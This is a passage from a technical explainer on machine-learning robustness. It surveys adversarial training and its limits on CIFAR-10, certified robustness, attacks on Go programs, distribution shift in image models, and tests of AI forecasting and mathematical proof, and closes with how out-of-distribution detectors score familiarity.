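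## How far has adversarial training got?

None of the theorems about computing time rules out a feasible way to train robust networks for ordinary tasks. Adversarial training is the method that researchers have worked on most, and most of them measure it on the same small problem: classifying CIFAR-10 photos after an attacker has changed each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest known attack, has risen from 44% for the best network of 2018 to about 75% now. That is a lot of progress, but the training takes a lot of computing and protects only against the kind of changes that the network trained on.

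### The training loop

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make a network's average loss small, where the loss $L$ measures how wrong its output is. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the threat model:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

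Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its label, $f_\theta$ is the network, $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the image, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a typical version of the loop:

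1. Take a batch of labelled images and add a small random change to each.
2. Work out for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move it by 2/255 in that direction. If a value is now more than 8/255 from the original, bring it back to the limit.
3. Repeat the second step until it has run ten times.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, then go on to the next batch.

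The search has to start again for every batch because the network keeps changing, so a round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Step 4 often uses a loss called TRADES, which adds the ordinary loss on the original image to a penalty for how far the attacker's change moves the network's answer. Engineers choose the penalty's weight.

If the search in steps 2 and 3 fails to fool the network, there may be no damaging change, or the search may be too weak. The same problem arises in testing, so without a proof, a figure for robust accuracy is only an upper bound. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore tests each network with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and also records a lower figure when somebody finds a stronger attack. One network from 2021 scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but only 64.20% once testers added images altered to fool the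 network it was built on.

### The record on CIFAR-10

These are the most robust networks on RobustBench from each year that set a new record, as the leaderboard stood in April 2026:

| Year | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

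A network with ordinary training classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, and 0% under attack. Adversarial training prevents nearly three quarters of these failures. But about 22 of the 30 percentage points gained since 2018 came in the first two years.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained the 2024 network. MeanSparse, a variant that adds an operation to this network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) treats the variant as the most robust, but RobustBench ranks it second because a stronger attack lowers its score to 73.10%.

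A newer result is probably better than both. Wu, Song and colleagues report 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% ordinary accuracy in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They used a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and compares all of them with one another. Most earlier record holders were convolutional networks, which build up from local patterns. The new network isn't on the leaderboard, and the team ran AutoAttack themselves. I still expect the robust accuracy figure to hold up, because the large corrections on RobustBench mostly concern networks with unusual extra components, and this one has none.

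### Why the curve flattens

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether the remaining failures would disappear with more computing power. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters (adjustable numbers), on up to 100 million artificial images from generators of varying quality. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss under attack from the size of the network and the amount of data. For images of perfect quality it is

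$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of images, and the other letters are fitted constants. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but $E$ stays however much one spends. When the team converted the loss into accuracy, this floor corresponded to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

The formula made good predictions within the range of the experiments, including for the loss on images from two generators that the team had left out of the fit. It also implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computing used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computing, reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network.

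According to the fit, reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. Training the record network took somewhat more than $10^{21}$. The estimate extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude and assumes that the method and the type of network stay the same, so it is better evidence that scaling up the 2024 method is hopeless than that the problem is unsolvable. Bartoldson and colleagues call for better algorithms and architectures.

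The team then checked whether people could do better than 90%. Their best network failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 classified the altered versions of those images. If people got the other 7,371 right, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%.

People fell short partly because the attack had changed what some images show. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people saw the same wrong object as the network, such as a frog where there had been a bird. A classifier that labels such an image "frog" is arguably right, but the test counts it as a failure. Perfect robust accuracy on this test is therefore impossible for a reason that has little to do with learning.

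Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so a gap of 17 points remains. The human figures are rough, though, because they come from only three people, all from the team. The three also misclassified some of the images before any alteration, which accounts for perhaps a third of their shortfall. On the other hand, the attack was aimed at the network, and one aimed at people might fool them more often. The two estimates of 90% could easily match partly by coincidence.

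### Three predicted costs

Theorists have predicted that a robust network needs more data and more parameters, and loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs. Each prediction comes from a proof about simplified data.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes of input with $d$ values each. Every value is about $+1$ or $-1$ on average, with the signs reversed between the classes, plus noise with a typical size of up to about $d^{1/4}$. A single labelled example is enough to classify new inputs accurately. The example gives a poor estimate of each value's average, but the errors largely cancel when the classifier adds up thousands of values. An attacker who can shift every value slightly makes the errors add up instead. To prevent this, the learner must estimate each average fairly well, which takes about $\sqrt d$ examples,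 ignoring constants and logarithms. For $d=3072$ that is about 55 times as much data.

Robust networks need a lot of images. Wu and colleagues trained a network on only CIFAR-10's training photos, and it got 56.85% right under an attack somewhat weaker than AutoAttack. When they trained it on nine parts generated images to one part real photos, it got 73.77%. Its accuracy without an attack also rose, from 77.16% to 94.40%, so the training photos alone were too few for both ordinary and robust accuracy.

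But the generator had itself learned from the CIFAR-10 photos, so the extra images added no new observations of the world. The 50,000 original photos evidently contained more information about robust rules than direct training was extracting. At least for this dataset, the apparent shortage of data was partly due to the training method.

The trade-off with ordinary accuracy comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. In their example, one feature matches the label 95% of the time, and an attacker can't change it enough to matter. Thousands of other features are each only slightly related to the label, but their average predicts it more than 99% of the time. Tiny changes to all of them reverse that average. If a classifier's ordinary error is $\delta$, its robust accuracy is then at most

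$$\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,\delta = 19\,\delta .$$

A classifier that is right 99% of the time on unaltered inputs can therefore have a robust accuracy of at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature gets 95% for both accuracy on unaltered inputs and robust accuracy.

Bunzel compared the ordinary accuracy of the networks on RobustBench with that of standard networks with the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, the RobustBench networks were on average 7.59 points less accurate. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the gap was 17.47 points, or 13.96 when Bunzel counted only exact matches of architecture. These averages include many early networks, and the gap has shrunk since.

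In the table above, ordinary and robust accuracy rise together, which a fixed trade-off would not allow. Wu and colleagues' network is more accurate on unaltered images than the standard network on RobustBench, although the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.50%. When the team raised the weight of the TRADES penalty from 2 to 6, ordinary accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy stayed between 70.69% and 71.31%. Robustness still comes with some loss of ordinary accuracy, but nobody has shown that this loss is unavoidable for natural images. In Tsipras's example, the conflict arises because the only reliable feature is wrong 5% of the time, and people seem to find better features in photos.

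Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, predict the cost in parameters. Suppose that a network with $p$ parameters fits $n$ training examples with $d$ dimensions, including some of the random noise in their labels. Then, under certain conditions, the steepest slope of its output is at least of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

About $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ training examples, but a network needs about $nd$ to fit them smoothly, where $d$ is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is roughly 150 million.

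Three networks on RobustBench can be compared fairly cleanly because one team trained them all with the same 100 million generated images. Robust accuracy rose from 58.50% with about 11 million parameters to 63.38% with about 36 million and 66.10% with 267 million. Ordinary accuracy rose by only 1.4 points over the same range, so size mattered more for robustness than for ordinary accuracy, in line with the theorem.

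However, 150 million parameters doesn't seem to be a threshold. Bartoldson's network with 79 million parameters beat an older one more than three times its size. The theorem also assumes that inputs are widely spread out, which natural images probably aren't. If the relevant $d$ is closer to the 20 or so dimensions that Salvatore and colleagues measured for photos of one class, $nd$ is only about a million. And a network can have a steep slope somewhere without being fragile on most images.

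### Proofs for one neighbourhood

Measured robust accuracy depends on how good the attacks used in the test are. A certificate avoids this by proving that the output can't change within a stated region around an input. The most widely applicable method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The system classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer.

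Suppose that the noise on each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The answer then can't change if the attacker moves the image by a total distance of less than

$$R=\frac{s}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

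The formula follows from a limit on how fast the probabilities can change. Moving the image by a distance $r$ moves all its noisy copies by $r$. In the worst case, the classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, so $p_A$ falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/s)$ and $p_B$ rises to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+r/s)$. The two are equal when $r=R$. With $s=0.5$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, the radius $R$ is $0.25\times(2.33+2.33)$, or about 1.16.

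The proof works for any classifier, however large or badly understood, because it uses only the noise. But it takes a lot of computing time, because engineers have to estimate $p_A$ from samples. Cohen and colleagues typically used 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Even if the classifier gives every copy the same label, the 99.9% confidence lower bound on $p_A$ is about 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 1.9 for $s=0.5$. More noise allows a larger radius but also hides the object in the image.

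A radius of 1.16 is modest. It covers a change of about 5/255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image, but not a change of 8/255, which is a distance of 1.74. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised this to 71% by using an image generator to remove the noise before classifying. But an ImageNet image has so many values that a radius of 0.5 covers a change of only a third of 1/255 to each.

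Other methods directly certify robustness within the 8/255 limit. RobustBench lists a 2020 network certified this way, with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%. Attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%, so the proven figure is at most 0.4 percentage points below the true one. However, the network's accuracy without any attack is only 44.73%.

A certificate also doesn't show whether the answer is right. If a smoothed classifier confidently calls a truck a frog, it gets a certificate for "frog". Each certificate covers only the neighbourhood of an input that the system has already received. A slide from a new hospital lies far outside the neighbourhoods of the training slides. The system can compute a new certificate for it, but that certificate would prove only that slightly altered versions of the slide get the same answer, which may be wrong.

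### Changes that the network didn't train on

The 8/255 limit is a convenient choice, but it doesn't describe what attackers do. Under it, an attacker can change every pixel value by about 3% of its range but can't turn a single pixel from black to white. The training objective covers only changes within the limit, so the network's behaviour beyond it depends on its inductive bias.

*Auto-ART* (2026) describes tests on ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, all built for the limit of 8/255 per pixel. The tests also included attacks that limit the total distance or the sum of the changes, which allow large changes to a few pixels. The tests exposed worst-case failures that the standard test had missed. A single robust accuracy figure can therefore mislead anyone who doesn't know which changes an attacker will choose.

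Larger changes of the same type are also much harder to withstand. For a small adversarially trained network, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports robust accuracies of 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. A classifier that gave every image the same label would score 10%. Some of this decline must be unavoidable, since larger changes make more images invalid.

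### Hardening superhuman Go programs

In a board game, the attacker is an opponent who can play any legal move, so researchers don't need to set an artificial limit on changes to the input. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, chose Go because it looked like an easy case for robustness. The best programs are far stronger than people, an opponent has few options at each turn, and playing robustly shouldn't conflict with playing well.

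*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, running at a superhuman setting. The attacker lost to amateurs, but it beat KataGo by steering games towards large ring-shaped groups of stones, which KataGo misjudged. Human experts learned to win the same way.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games from such positions. By December 2023, KataGo no longer lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 65% of games against that version when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. They also found an attack that exploited an unrelated weakness. After Wu added examples of both new attacks to the training, another attacker won 56% of games against the May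 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

The team's own defence, which was closer to the loop used for images, made attacks considerably harder but didn't stop them. For nine rounds, they alternated between training an attacker against KataGo and training KataGo against the attacker. The final program beat the attackers from all earlier rounds nearly every time. But the last attacker, trained with about a quarter of the computing power that had gone into the defended program, won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. A separately trained attacker won 81% at 512 positions but only 4% at 4,096. The original attacker had won 97% at 4,096 against the undefended KataGo.

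Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from that network's bias towards local patterns. An attacker adapted to the new program won 78% of games against it, again by exploiting ring-shaped groups.

Wu gave a plausible explanation in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research. Ring-shaped groups vary in size, in what they enclose and in how the surrounding stones are arranged, so the number of possible situations is enormous. These situations rarely occur when the program plays against itself, so it has little data on them, and what it learns about ordinary groups doesn't carry over well enough. Each attacker finds and exploits one or two flaws, leaving the rest for the next attacker.

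The unrelated weakness looks much like the red-pixel problem. A rule against repeating earlier positions makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. Wu found that in the rest, the network's predictions stayed the same whichever version of the rule was in force. Practice games had done almost nothing to train the network to distinguish between the versions.

People handle the ring-shaped groups easily once someone has explained them, so these failures don't suggest that robust play is impossible. Tseng and colleagues found that learning to defend against any fixed attack took little computing power, and they think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. The main obstacle was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them.

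In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) later combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. Starting from positions that already contained a ring, the original attacker beat this network in 23.91% of games and a purely convolutional network of similar depth in 70.44%. But the team didn't train a new attacker against their network, and KataGo had been vulnerable to a new attacker even after winning every game against the original one.

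Tseng and colleagues also suggested training against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this idea in the fighting game Street Fighter. Programs trained this way were generally harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent, but a newly trained attacker eventually beat each of them more than half the time.

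## Do larger models cope better with ordinary shifts?

Most distribution shifts happen without an attacker, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner, somebody moves a wildlife camera, or people ask a language model about events after its training ended. Larger models usually make fewer errors after such shifts. But developers also train them on more varied data, so inputs that were out-of-distribution for an older model often aren't for a newer one. This makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from better generalisation.

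### Old classifiers, new photos

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second ImageNet test set, ImageNet-V2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They were trying to avoid a shift, yet existing classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it than on the original test set.

Much of that drop was a statistical artefact. The team chose photos partly by how many crowd workers agreed with the label, and with only a few workers per photo, some unclear photos were included by chance. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues corrected for this in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) and estimated that about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

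The ranking of the classifiers barely changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old photos came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues found similar patterns in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) for several other shifts, including satellite images from later years and wildlife cameras in new places. If $a_P$ is a network's accuracy on the training distribution and $a_Q$ its accuracy after the shift, then roughly

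$$\Phi^{-1}(a_Q)=s\,\Phi^{-1}(a_P)+b,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the bell-curve function, as before, and the constants $s$ and $b$ depend on the shift. Networks of different sizes and designs lie close to the same line if their training data come from the same source.

So a larger network does better after the shift, but only by about as much as its ordinary accuracy predicts. The gap between accuracy before and after the shift can still shrink a lot. With $s=1$ and $b=-0.5$, a network with 84% accuracy falls to 69%, while one with 97.7% accuracy falls only to 93.3%.

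The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data doesn't always hold, though. On the tumour images that Koh and colleagues used, for example, networks with similar accuracy at the familiar hospitals could differ widely in accuracy at a new one.

### How CLIP left the line

In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP was far above the line for ImageNet. Radford, Kim and colleagues describe it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained it to match 400 million images from the web with the text that accompanied them. It can then classify a photo by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog", without any training on ImageNet's labels. They compared it with a standard network, ResNet-101, that had the same accuracy on ImageNet:

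| Test images | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Household objects in odd positions and places | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |

Fitting a classifier to ImageNet's labels on top of CLIP's features raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by nine percentage points, to 85.4%, but slightly lowered its average accuracy on the shifted sets. The gain was apparently specific to ImageNet.

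CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues examined five possible causes of its robustness: the size of the training set, its variety, the use of language in training, the use of language in testing, and the loss function. They recovered the text that had originally accompanied some of ImageNet's photos, and trained a CLIP-style model and an ordinary classifier on the same images. The CLIP-style model was no more robust than the classifier. The variety of the training images explained most of CLIP's advantage, and the other factors explained little or none of it.

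### Learning what stays the same

Before CLIP, many researchers hoped to get robustness from a better training objective instead of more varied data. The best-known proposal is *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). It assumes that the training data come from several environments, such as different hospitals, and looks for features that predict the label equally well in all of them. With $\varphi$ for the part of the network that computes features, $w$ for the classifier on top, and $\mathcal{R}_e$ for the error in environment $e$, the aim is

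$$\min_{\varphi,\,w}\ \sum_e \mathcal{R}_e(w\circ\varphi)\quad\text{such that } w \text{ minimises } \mathcal{R}_e(\,\cdot\circ\varphi) \text{ for every } e.$$

A single classifier therefore has to be the best possible one in each environment separately.

Arjovsky and colleagues demonstrated this on coloured handwritten digits. The network classifies each digit as low or high. The digit's shape matches the label only 75% of the time, because the team flipped a quarter of the labels. Colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test. A network trained the ordinary way relied on colour, the better predictor in the training data, and scored 17.1% in the test. The invariant method can't use colour, because the best prediction from colour differs between the two training environments. It scored 66.9%, against a maximum of 75% for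 any rule that ignores colour.

The method works only if the link between an unreliable feature and the label varies between environments. If colour had matched the label 90% of the time in both, the method would have had no evidence that colour was unreliable and would have used it too. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that even in a simple linear model the method can fail unless there are more environments than unreliable features. In the nonlinear case it can fail badly unless the test data are similar enough to the training data, although it was meant to handle test data that differ.

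In practice the special methods did little better than ordinary training. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets that each contain several domains, such as photos, cartoons and sketches of the same objects. They trained each method on all domains but one and tested it on the remaining one, using the same network and the same amount of tuning for every method. None of the fourteen methods beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. Many earlier gains had apparently come from weak baselines or inconsistent tuning.

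This doesn't show that invariance is a bad idea. It shows that a few labelled domains carry little information about which features will stay reliable, so newer methods try to get that information elsewhere. Bai, Currie and colleagues (2026), in *GRIT*, use pairs of inputs that ought to get the same answer, such as the same bird against two backgrounds. The method works as follows:

1. Run both members of each pair through a network that has already been trained, and subtract one set of features from the other.
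2. Find the few directions in which these differences are largest.
3. Remove those directions from the features of every training example, then train a classifier on what is left.

On versions of the coloured digits and of a bird dataset with misleading backgrounds, the method improved the average result of all eight training methods the researchers combined it with. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the part of the error that comes from having few and noisy pairs shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of pairs. But somebody still has to know roughly which shift to expect, because even a thousand pairs that vary only the background provide no information about a change of camera. On a dataset of car photos with two misleading features, the method worked best with pairs for both.

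### Does adversarial training help with ordinary shifts?

Adversarial training might also help with natural shifts, since it makes networks ignore some details that people ignore too, but the early evidence was discouraging. Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) and found that robustness to artificial changes mostly didn't carry over to natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception to their negative results, and it helped in several cases.

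Adversarial training can make a network rely more on a misleading feature. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) works out when this happens in a simplified setting. Each example has a core feature, which always reflects the true label, and a misleading feature, which usually does. Wang, Pan and Wang train a classifier, alter the examples to fool it, and train a second classifier on the altered examples. They then test the second classifier on data where the misleading feature is useless.

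The result can go either way, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the core feature has strength 1, and the misleading feature also has strength 1 but points to the right label only 75% of the time. The misleading feature's average pull towards the right label is then $0.75-0.25=0.5$, compared with 1 for the core feature. If the attack shifts both features by 0.25 against the label, the core feature's average pull falls to 0.75 and the misleading feature's falls to 0.25. The ratio of the misleading feature's pull to the core feature's falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so the second classifier relies on the misleading feature less. If the misleading feature instead has strength 2 and is right 95% of the time, the same attack lowers its average pull from 1.8 to 1.55. The ratio then rises from 1.8 to about 2.1, so the second classifier relies on the misleading feature more.

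This matches what Wang and colleagues found. Changes with a limit on each feature helped when the data were moderately biased. When the data were heavily biased, they helped only if the core feature was easy to learn. In many other cases the changes did harm. All of the experiments, including a check with standard adversarial training, used synthetic data, so the result is not a sound basis for predicting what happens at a new hospital. It suggests that robust accuracy and accuracy under ordinary shift are different properties and need separate tests.

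### Vision-language models on awkward photos

Models that take both images and text have trained on so much of the web that it is hard to find photos they haven't encountered. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore look for objects that such models have probably learned poorly, because the object doesn't fit the scene or has an unusual form. They use two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well each object's name matches the photo, and count an object as shifted if its score is very low or another object's name scores higher. The hard items are those that both models flag. The questions are simple, such as whether the image contains a bus, and random guessing is right 50% of the time.

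| Model | Ordinary items | Flagged by one model | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.95% | 73.37% | 65.13% |
| Gemini | 91.12% | 71.78% | 63.54% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.73% | 68.65% | 66.26% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.35% | 64.65% | 68.70% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.66% | 72.37% | 58.49% |

Size doesn't help much in this table. GPT-4o is probably far larger than the three models in the bottom rows, yet two of them beat it on the hard items. But in a separate test on harder photos, GPT-4o was the best of all ten models at recognising objects, scoring 76.38% against 56.52% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Asking the models to work step by step raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard items to 73.45% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the ordinary ones to 78.13%.

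The drop of 20 to 30 points probably overstates the effect of unfamiliarity. The items were selected because they were difficult for two models, and a tiny bus half hidden behind a tree is difficult whether or not the training data contained similar ones. Some of the tested models also use CLIP's image encoder, so they may make the same mistakes as CLIP. Lin and colleagues tried other scoring models, and accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points, but those models work in much the same way as CLIP. Testing people on the same items would give the fairest comparison.

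All ten models date from 2024 or early 2025, several generations before the leading models of late 2026. The more informative tests of recent systems use text, because the questions can be about things nobody knew when the model was trained.

### Forecasts of later events

Questions in a forecasting tournament are about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't have been in the training data. Since 2024, the forecasting platform Metaculus has compared a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. A score of 0 means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap between the teams is far too small to distinguish from luck ($p=0.935$).

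Other comparisons support the same conclusion. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, and in September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. The average system is much weaker than the best. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual system.

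These results are good evidence that competence can extend to facts from after training. They also include the failures, because a bad forecast lowers the score. But the shift may be milder than it looks. A question about whether a European country will restrict data centres resembles thousands of older questions about regulation, even though its answer is new. The systems also read current news, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains, and this supplies some of the information that their training data lack, much as a list of candidate terms did for SINDy. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, class this kind of retrieval as a method of domain adaptation. And a tie with professionals doesn't mean that the forecasts are reliable, since professionals are often wrong too.

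### Proofs that nobody had written

New mathematics is a more demanding test, because a model can't have read a proof that no one has written. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the company's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. It also reported that they had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how slow any method for solving logic puzzles such as 3-SAT must be. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs line by line, accepted both results.

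So the models can produce correct arguments that were not in their training data and that experts had failed to find for decades. This is hard to reconcile with the view that learned systems only recombine near copies of their examples. But the training data did include the definitions, the techniques and thousands of related proofs, so it's unclear how far outside the training distribution these problems are.

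The proofs are very weak evidence of reliability, because a proof checker discards the failed attempts and people see only the correct proof. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in only 1% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 99.3%.

OpenAI hasn't published enough to calculate its models' real success rate on long-standing maths problems. Its release of 6 October covered at least 372 solved problems out of about 4,000 it posed, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). That is about 9%, which is very high for such problems, but the company didn't say which problems its models failed to solve or how they failed.

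First Proof gives a better idea of what happens without a checker, because it uses research problems with no published solutions and has experts judge the answers. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that in the organisers' own trial in early 2026, leading models confidently offered proofs of all ten problems, but only two were correct. In a new round that summer, the best model solved six out of ten (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). Both rounds came before the October results, and current models would probably do better. The eight confident failures still matter, because a user without an expert to consult would have had no easy way to spot them.

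Open-ended research has no checker. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes a July 2026 preprint in which researchers gave AI agents six days and the questions behind two unpublished papers. The original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Two papers are a tiny sample, but a proof checker would have hidden the listed weaknesses, such as failing to back out of dead ends.

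In most uses of AI, wrong answers are harder to filter out than in formal mathematics, where a program can check each proof. A hospital can't discard a tumour classifier's wrong answers, because if it could identify them, it wouldn't need the classifier.

### Better generalisation or wider training?

A larger model may make fewer errors on some type of input, such as sketches, because it has learned rules from photos that also work on sketches, or because its training data contains more sketches. In the second case, sketches are no longer out-of-distribution, and the model's success on them is not evidence of how it will handle inputs that are still missing from the data. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know what the model will do with an input that nobody thought to include, though not to a company that only cares about sketches.

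To tell the two apart, researchers can remove a type of input from the training data, retrain, and test on that type. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues did a version of this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They removed the training images that most resembled the test images, until the rest were no more similar to the test images than ImageNet's training photos are. CLIP lost accuracy on some test sets but still did well overall, so its performance doesn't depend on near copies of the test images.

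*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), by members of the same group, trained CLIP models only on natural photos, leaving out drawings, paintings and other renditions. The models lost a substantial part of CLIP's accuracy on such images. Together, the two experiments suggest that CLIP needs some drawings in training, but those drawings don't have to look like the test images. That is real generalisation, but mostly within a style that the training data cover. The networks trained on the Duffing oscillator likewise needed some data from the second basin.

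Both experiments used fairly small versions of CLIP, so they don't show whether a much larger model would manage without the drawings. A developer could test this by training models of several sizes twice, once with a particular type of input and once without it. If the gap between the two versions on that type of input closes as the models grow, larger models are generalising better beyond the training distribution. If both versions improve on ordinary inputs but the gap stays, the apparent robustness of large models comes from the coverage of their training data. The answer could easily differ between drawings, rare languages and unfamiliar kinds of moral dilemma.

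Only the developers of the largest language models could run this test on them, because outsiders don't have the training data. Training each version from scratch would be very expensive, and even a developer would struggle to remove a type of text completely, because much of the web discusses, quotes or paraphrases the rest of it. Outsiders can instead use questions about events after the model was trained, as forecasting tournaments do, or unpublished problems, as First Proof does. Both methods ensure that the answer is new, but the type of question may still be familiar.

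## Can a system recognise inputs it was not trained for?

A tumour classifier can abstain on slides from a new hospital if it recognises that they are unusual, even if it couldn't classify them correctly. The usual methods of OOD detection miss many inputs from outside the training distribution, and no method can catch every possible kind. Guarantees exist for systems that abstain, but those systems may have to abstain on nearly everything unfamiliar.

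### Scoring how familiar an input looks

Most detectors give each input a familiarity score and flag the input if the score is below a threshold. For a classifier, the simplest score is the highest probability it assigns to any class. The detector treats an input as familiar if the network gives "cat" a probability of 98%, but flags it if the network's best guess gets only 40%.

Another common score uses the network's internal features. Let $e(x)$ be the list of numbers that the second-to-last layer computes for an input $x$, let $\mu_c$ be the average of these lists over the training examples of class $c$, and let $\Sigma$ be a matrix that records how the features vary together. The score is

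$$s(x)=-\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c),$$

which is minus the squared distance to the nearest class average. This distance, called the Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to a deviation in a direction where the training features barely vary.

Engineers can also build a detector by training a generative model to estimate $p(x)$ directly, the probability density of an input under the training distribution, and flagging inputs for which it is low. With a language model, they can use perplexity, which is high when the model predicts the words of a text poorly.

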